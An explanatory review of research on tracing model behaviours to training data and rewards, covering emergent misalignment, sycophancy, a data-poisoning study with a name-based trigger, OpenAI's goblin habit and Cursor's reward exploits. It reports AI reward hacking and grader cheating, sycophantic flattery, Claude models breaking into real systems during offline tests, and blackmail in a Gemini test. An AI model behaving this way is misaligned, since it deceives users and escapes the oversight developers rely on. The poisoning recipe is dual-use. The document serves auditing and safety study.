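Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2026, Rosser and Lee, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, used it to test whether attribution methods could find a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove before retraining.

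| How they chose the documents | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe, a linear classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each document | 97% | 0.0% |

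Every method did better than random removal, although EK-FAC was only slightly better. The test was easy because half the data was bad and a language model could recognise it by reading. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Unless that difference is noise between runs, some pieces of bad advice must have had more effect than others.

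Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this with supervised training sets that contained only bad advice. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to about 45%. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each selection. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The examples therefore contribute unequally to the misalignment, and influence scores can be used to identify which contribute more.

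But the examples' effects are not additive. Removing a random fifth of them barely changed the rate, although a fifth of the full set's roughly 40-point increase would be about 8 points. Training on a random 5%, about 300 examples, raised the rate about as much as the full set did, rather than by 2 points. Those examples were enough on their own, much like A or B in the middle column of the toy table, although a different selection of the same size gave a rate of only 20%. So if removing some of the bad advice doesn't change the rate, that is no evidence that the removed advice was harmless.

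The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Paulo and colleagues add that their scores cannot reveal interactions between kinds of example.

*Concept Influence*, also on supervised training, reports that training on the most influential 10% to 20% of a data mixture could make a model more "evil", as rated by a language model, than training on all of it. With insecure code, the rating rose roughly tenfold, from about 1 out of 100. However, half of each mixture was harmless, and this selection removed most of that half, which may explain part of the increase.

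The same work includes a test on real conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on the 5% that looked safest had an "evil" rating of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on everything. The two models followed instructions equally well, so the other 95% of the data was redundant for instruction following.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence concerns whole reward signals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reasoning models became broadly misaligned when trained with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow domain. This result identifies the grader as the cause but does not show whether a few rollouts caused most of the misalignment. The grader supplied only a score, and the paper suggests that training may have drawn on a representation of misalignment already present in the model.

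### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee's main experiment applied the same methods to behaviours that nobody had planted. They took OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and mid-training, a later stage focused on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of Ai2's supervised data. They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

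For most of these behaviours, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents worked no better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 10% of the data did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, whichever method was used to select the documents.

Removing the documents that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks made the model mention such frameworks less, but this apparent success was misleading. The model had learned little from fine-tuning in general, and scored like the starting model on all the other behaviours too.

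Refusal was the exception, because filtering out the top-ranked refusal documents reduced it more than removing random documents did. Training only on coding problems did not increase refusal, but adding those documents to the coding problems restored the increase. Removing the documents and adding them had opposite effects, which is good evidence that they cause refusals.

The other behaviours all appeared to some extent after training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone. Coding problems were enough to make the model present both sides of an argument and lean liberal, so removing documents about politics would have been very unlikely to prevent either behaviour.

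Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training documents, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A commenter on their post questioned this result, citing a quick replication with Claude. In it, removing bold from the right documents did lower the share, but removing it from only the coding documents, which the commenter took to be the original test, did not. The replication's starting model also used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original study. The commenter warned that the replication might contain errors, so the bold-text result is unsettled.

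### Taught or only brought out?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the documents. Alternatively, the starting model may already have them as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning brings out.

They lean towards the persona explanation for OLMo 3. The starting model gave a usable assistant-like answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning. When they counted only usable answers, or started the starting model's reasoning with "Okay", its behaviour moved closer to that of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared.

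Another commenter pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had partly addressed this by repeating the removals for two behaviours on a version without mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

The persona explanation is incomplete. When both models continued an answer that had been started for them, the results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to validate feelings. If so, filtering should have had something to remove, but it failed. The signal may have been spread across many documents, or the methods may have ranked the documents badly. The financial-advice test does not show which is true, because the bad advice was much easier to recognise.

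If fine-tuning only brings out a behaviour that originated in an earlier training stage, ranking the fine-tuning data will not reveal that origin. If many documents each contribute a little to the behaviour, even a perfectly accurate ranking may be useless because no document stands out.

The difficulty extends beyond small open models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering supervised data often works surprisingly poorly for Gemini. It examines three traits, including expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date, and considers seven possible reasons for the failures.

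### Which stage makes a model sycophantic?

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training can greatly increase sycophancy even when the data doesn't reward agreement. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training rewards agreement. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with short replies such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

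The DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. None showed the assistant abandoning a correct answer. Accepted answers agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). Blank and colleagues then tried Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, which had worked for harmful requests in OLMo 2, but removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

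The cause is much easier to find when the change is attributed to larger groups of examples. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels swapped gave 0.6%. About 75,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, were enough to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset, which explains why filtering is so hard.

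DPO rewards whatever makes an answer more typical of the accepted model than of the rejected one. If models $C$ and $R$ write all the accepted and rejected answers, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities the two models give to answer $y$. This can include a difference in sycophancy that no single pair makes visible. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, though, so the ratio partly reflects differences in size and ability. Training the model to imitate the accepted answers, without the rejected ones, produced less than half of DPO's increase.

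Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about preference training. They ran three benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the Perez benchmark measures how often it adopts the user's opinion, and ELEPHANT measures how often it flatters or spares the user when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

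Both studies tested OLMo 3 7B:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues' short challenges | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| SycEval | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Perez | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The first two measures conflict most directly. Both count correct answers abandoned under pressure, but DPO adds 20 points to one and only 3.3 to the other. SycEval's rebuttals are much stronger, escalating from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The model already gave in to them 60% of the time before DPO, which may have hidden a change that milder challenges reveal. Both studies found that the official DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. When Blank and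 colleagues replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled this sycophancy.

Findings about reinforcement learning also conflict. Blank and colleagues found little change during reinforcement learning, but that stage produced the largest rise in OLMo 3's Perez score, 11.7 points.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts are partly an artefact of measurement. A model may change its answer because the user's claim had a large effect or because its confidence in the original answer was low, and post-training mostly changes that confidence. This criticism applies to Blank and colleagues' measure and to SycEval.

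Yang and colleagues' percentages also make the early stages look more important than they were. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50% on the Perez benchmark. OLMo 3 scored 29.6 points above that after supervised fine-tuning and 43.5 points above it at the end of training. About 68% of the final excess was therefore present after supervised fine-tuning, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 85%.

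Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy. Supervised and preference examples had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 saw about 17 times as many supervised examples. These averages and counts are weak evidence about the cause because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and accepted answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families. Many of the supervised examples also came from models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have indirectly affected the supervised stage.

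*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the usual explanation. In three preference datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Google DeepMind compared released Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved very similarly on most safety tests, which suggests that the later stages, including reinforcement learning, contributed little. One commenter replied that Gemini's safety training by reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case the result may not apply to other developers' models.

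The evidence suggests that models can be quite sycophantic before preference training, and that preference training can make them much more so when the accepted answers come from a more sycophantic model. Blank and colleagues' label swap is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of successive checkpoints, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy.

### Clean data that activates poisoned data

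In the sycophancy example, many pairs could substitute for one another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to study the opposite case, in which two kinds of data have an effect only together.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

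The extra training steps were not the reason, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Removing the names from all the prompts also eliminated the German answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists show the model that the task itself does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the learned behaviour is

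$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and $q = 1$, $L$ is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when the clean data is included.

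Differentiating the formula at the full dataset gives each poisoned example an influence score about 400 times that of each clean one. The scores of all 100,000 clean examples sum to less than 0.01, but removing those examples together lowers $L$ by 0.73. A list ranked by influence would put the poisoned examples first and give almost no sign that the clean ones were necessary.

A similar effect occurred with misalignment. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed a grading criterion, with a system prompt asking the model to do whatever passed the grader. After training on 970 of these, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones, the rate more than doubled, to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. A safety test of a model trained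 only on the poisoned examples would have found almost no increase in misalignment.

The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to be strong. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. The effect also depends on the optimiser. In tests on a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the German answers appeared with AdamW but never with plain SGD, so an influence score based on SGD could miss the effect.

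## How have developers traced changes in models already in use?

When a released model starts behaving oddly, its developer can search production traffic, training logs and reward signals that outside researchers rarely see. A few companies have published accounts of such searches. They compared reward signals, tracked how often a behaviour occurred, and looked for flaws in the rules that turn user behaviour into rewards. None reported ranking individual rollouts by influence. The companies chose which cases to publish, so their accounts can't show how often such searches fail.

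### Goblins in ChatGPT

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

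A before-and-after comparison like this shows that something changed, but part of the change may come from users asking different questions. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate and did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

Creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, they therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

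OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the clustering doesn't show that training was responsible. The instructions asked for playful language, which could lead any model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy more often. Giving the same questions and instructions to older models would have helped separate these explanations. The clustering also left a third of the mentions unexplained.

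### Comparing rewards for the same task

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs within a task is a good choice, because an answer's advantage also depends on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers contain the word, and each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. For a small step size $\eta$, the share changes by about

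$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over answers with and without the word. For a rare word, the relative growth per update is roughly $\eta$ times the gap in advantage. If that product is 1%, a hundred updates multiply the word's frequency by about 2.7, close to the rise after GPT-5.1. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures on a model's traits during training.

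If the reward gives playful answers higher scores, and playful answers mention goblins more often, the gap is positive and goblins become more common, even if the reward doesn't respond to the word itself. OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish a reward for goblins from a reward for playfulness, but either would explain the rise. The difference matters more for the repair, since deleting creature words would leave a reward for playfulness in place.

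OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets. If each of 21 datasets were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creature words, 16 or more would favour them only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although it is somewhat more likely because OpenAI singled out this signal for standing out from the others. Without the size of the difference, we can't tell how much of the rise this signal accounts for.

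The training algorithm can also magnify a small difference, as GRPO does when it divides advantages by their standard deviation. Cursor left this step out when training its coding model for that reason, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say whether it used this step.

In this investigation, OpenAI attributed the habit to a whole reward signal. It did not identify the rollouts that taught the habit, and did not need to, because it could remove the signal.

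### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit had spread to responses without them, OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred.

Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would any other cause that affected both conditions, such as another reward for chatty answers. The reward comparison makes such an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Equal relative growth can also occur alongside very different absolute increases. For example, mentions could triple from 0.78% to 2.34% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of other answers.

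Such transfer does not always happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. When the training prompt was a "playful mentor" persona, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt. In one set of experiments, the rate there was 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. In general, a habit spread less when the model's activations under the training prompt were further from those under its default prompt.

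Earlier training also affected how readily the habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt and then trained it again under other personas, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. A habit may therefore spread more readily in a later model that has already picked up some of it.

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the same researchers also found spread in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader that accepted a test function the model had written. Training under a "programmer" prompt raised the cheating rate under that prompt from 0% to 50%. Under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating, the rate was 54%. Penalising changes to the model's answers under its default prompt kept cheating at or below 0.2% under all four prompts they tested and preserved most of the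 gain in accuracy.

OpenAI describes a second way the habit of mentioning goblins could spread. Developers reuse model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit in one model's answers can become training data for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

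This is consistent with the proposed loop, but a word search shows only that the examples were there, not that removing them would have changed the model.

### The repairs as evidence

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause of the mentions. Employees noticed them as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the company published its explanation after Wired reported on that instruction.

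None of these repairs cleanly tests the explanation. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI did not retrain the model, so the drop shows the effect of the personality's instructions rather than of its reward. OpenAI removed the reward and the fine-tuning examples together, so a later model that didn't mention goblins would not show which of them had mattered.

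The filter could delete every answer that mentions a goblin and still leave the habit in place, if the habit spreads the way two of Gemini's traits did. Google DeepMind found that these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written Gemini's fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not.

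### What a controlled rerun would have added

OpenAI could have restarted from a checkpoint saved before the personality training and trained several copies with the Nerdy reward and several without it, keeping everything else the same. The difference in goblin mentions would have measured the reward's causal effect, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. If mentions outside Nerdy had risen just as much in the copies trained without the reward, OpenAI would have needed to look for another cause. Measuring the effect of reused answers would have required continuing the experiment into the next model's training.

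Meta has published a comparison close to this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on one reward, which came from a model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They then ran an A/B test, assigning users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

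| Weight on the heart reward | Heart reactions, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye in every turn, whatever the user wrote. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

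Han and colleagues traced this to the reward model's training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the reward model could learn to favour endings. The study connects user feedback to a reward and the reward to a policy, which most studies of human labels don't do. The link between feedback and reward is a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain the reward model without those messages. They also report only one model at each weight, so we don't know how much the rate of "bye" varies between training runs.

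### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI's investigation of sycophancy in GPT-4o, a year before the goblin report, was much less conclusive. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

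The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, but did not identify a particular change to the rewards. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, which he compared to a good outage postmortem.

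That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was more specific about the causes but less certain. The update combined several changes, including to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

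This could happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points overall and training makes it rarer. If the weight is 0.4, flattery gains 0.2 points overall and training makes it more common.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show which changes were responsible. OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests can miss an effect that appears only in combination. Comparing every combination of the three named changes would require training eight versions of the model. OpenAI published no such comparison, so the thumbs-up reward remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Research on open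 models doesn't settle the question either, because studies disagree about which training stage makes models sycophantic.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before launch, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small A/B test suggested that users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A policy trained to earn better ratings should do well on that measure even if the training has made its behavior worse.

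### Learning from users several times a day

Most developers release new models every few months, but Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has updated some of its models several times a day using live user behaviour. It first did this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The basic training formula requires actions from the current policy, so each update makes the previous data out of date.

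They illustrate the reward with a simple scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average. The policy should therefore make a suggestion only when users have more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

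Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests for serious regressions. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits were more likely to stay in users' code (+2.28%), and users sent fewer dissatisfied replies (−3.13%).

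Meta has updated the chatbot characters on its social apps more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions deployed between July 2024 and April 2025, each with a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight increased user engagement. Each version combined new data, reward models and training, so the test could show whether engagement had changed but not which feedback had caused the change. Composer, at its fastest rate, would produce more than 30 checkpoints during a test of that length.

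Nie and colleagues also found live user signals noisy. They relied mainly on preferences from trained annotators, and filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis. Of the user signals they tried, they kept only two: whether a user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. These helped select examples for supervised training.

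### Flaws in Cursor's rewards

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

This case would be difficult for a method that ranks rollouts, because the training data contained no broken calls. Broken calls could have become more common because training penalized everything else. Suppose a policy tries a hard task properly 95% of the time and makes a broken call 5% of the time. If a proper attempt fails and gets an advantage of −1, one update with a step size of 0.05 multiplies the probability of such attempts by $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.95. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the chance of a broken call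 rises to 5.2%. The log would contain only failed proper attempts, even though the cause was the rule that discarded the broken calls.

The second exploit involved a reward based partly on the edits Composer made. The model received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is sometimes right, just as it is sometimes best for Tab to show nothing. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues caught the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

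They don't explain how they discovered the first exploit, and they don't report a controlled rerun for either. The explanations are still more convincing than a correlation alone, because each identifies a specific flaw in the reward and how the policy could exploit it.

Cursor also watches for unwanted behaviour in simulated training and sometimes adds rewards to correct it. Composer 2, for example, had started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the next version on tasks where it had to rebuild features deleted from working software. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Monitoring agents helped Cursor find and diagnose these shortcuts.

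Even after a developer finds the right rollout, it may be hard to locate the decision that mattered. Composer's rollouts can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the points where the model went wrong. It inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond as it would have with the hint.

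Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to hide in live training because real users have work to finish and will notice if the model fails them. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring when the exploit pleases users, as sycophancy did in OpenAI's A/B test. At Meta, the version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts.

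## What does attribution add to an audit of a system that keeps training?

An auditor usually tests one version of a model, but a system that keeps training soon replaces that version. A single update changes little, so a test of one version is still informative about the next. However, many small changes in the same direction can add up and make the test a poor guide to later versions.

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 answers from a chatbot and none of them shows a harmful behaviour. The auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of that behaviour is below 0.1%. If the rate is just under 0.1% and a reward makes the behaviour 3% more common with each release, it will reach about 1.9% after 100 releases. Those releases would take about three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace for its coding agent, which is one every five hours.

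Comparing each release with the one before would not reveal the rise. The auditor would need about 18 million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from 0.103%, but only about 500 from each to tell 0.1% from 1.9%. An old version is therefore worth keeping as a fixed reference and running on the same prompts as the latest one.

### What an auditor could ask

Once a test has shown that something is different, an auditor could use attribution to help answer four questions:

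- What changed, and when?
- Which training signal caused it?
- Did a fix remove the cause or only the symptom?
- Will later versions inherit the behaviour?

An auditor can date the change from saved versions alone. If the rate has only risen, testing about seven of the 100 releases will find the one where it first passed 1%. The auditor then knows which training data to examine, although a gradual rise can't be traced to a single release.

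To find the signal responsible, the auditor needs a measurable attribution target, which is hard to define for a behaviour as vague as flattery. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source attribution library that offers one solution. The auditor generates several answers to a prompt that tends to bring out the behaviour, and a language model scores how strongly each answer shows it. The library uses those scores as rewards in a GRPO loss and takes the gradient of that loss as the target.

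Fixes often act on the symptom. Suppose the developer adds an instruction to the system prompt that cuts the behaviour by 90%, as OpenAI tried to do with goblins, but leaves the reward in place. If the behaviour keeps growing by 3% per release and the instruction stays equally effective, the rate will return to its original level after 78 releases, or about 16 days. An auditor can catch this early by testing the next few versions without the instruction, because a rate that keeps rising there means the cause is still active.

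Removing the reward stops it from reinforcing the behaviour further but doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, and the next version normally starts from the same parameters. A later model can also pick up the behaviour from a reused reward model or from training examples that an affected model wrote. To check for this, an auditor needs to know which checkpoint each version started from and which model wrote its examples.

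### Which records to keep

The methods covered so far need very different records.

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Exact replay | Starting parameters and optimiser state, every batch in its original order, step sizes |
| Rerunning part of training | A full checkpoint from before the suspected cause, the training code, the reward models in use at the time, and an environment that can run again |
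| Influence scores for one round | The policy at the start of the round, and its rollouts with their advantages |
| Influence scores over several rounds | The parameters and batch from every step |
| Comparing reward signals | The text of the rollouts, grouped by prompt, with a separate score from each reward |
| Tracing a change to human labels | The preference pairs and every version of the reward model trained on them |
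| Comparing activations | The models from before and after the change, and the text of the training examples |

Some of the records an audit needs are easy to overlook. A log that holds only the total reward can't show whether an answer scored well for being correct or for pleasing the user. Developers also retrain their reward models, and the current one may score an old answer differently, so the log has to record which version produced each score. It also has to include the optimiser state, because a rerun that starts Adam's running averages from zero diverges from the original run at the first update.

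The text itself is the most useful record. Hashes like those in Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace logs let an outsider confirm that a developer later hands over the same text it trained on, but they can't replace the text.

Anthropic's experience shows why it helps to keep more text than seems necessary. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but its search for relevant transcripts had missed some. The fourth turned up while staff were assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious.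 Anthropic was looking for incidents, not their causes in training, but an investigator tracing a behaviour to its cause also doesn't know in advance which records will matter.

### How much storage would it take?

Gradients are the bulkiest thing an auditor might want for each rollout. BehaviorTrace's model has 1.5 billion parameters, so one full gradient, at 4 bytes per number, takes about 6 GB. Nautiyal compresses it to a sketch of 65,536 numbers:

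$$65{,}536 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} \approx 262 \text{ kB}.$$

Sketches of a million rollouts then take up about 262 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Sketches of the 5.3 million rollouts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take up about 1.4 TB. The size of a sketch doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Smaller sketches would save space but lose accuracy. Nautiyal estimates the noise in a cosine similarity at about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a sketch of $d$ numbers. With 128 numbers, a million rollouts would fit in about half a gigabyte, but the noise would be about 0.09, close to the smallest real similarity in BehaviorTrace (0.11). With 65,536 numbers, the noise is about 0.004.

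It is better to store the gradient of each answer's log-probability and the answer's advantage separately than to store their product. Because the compression is linear, an auditor can later multiply the compressed gradient by the recorded advantage, or by the advantage the answer would have had under a different reward.

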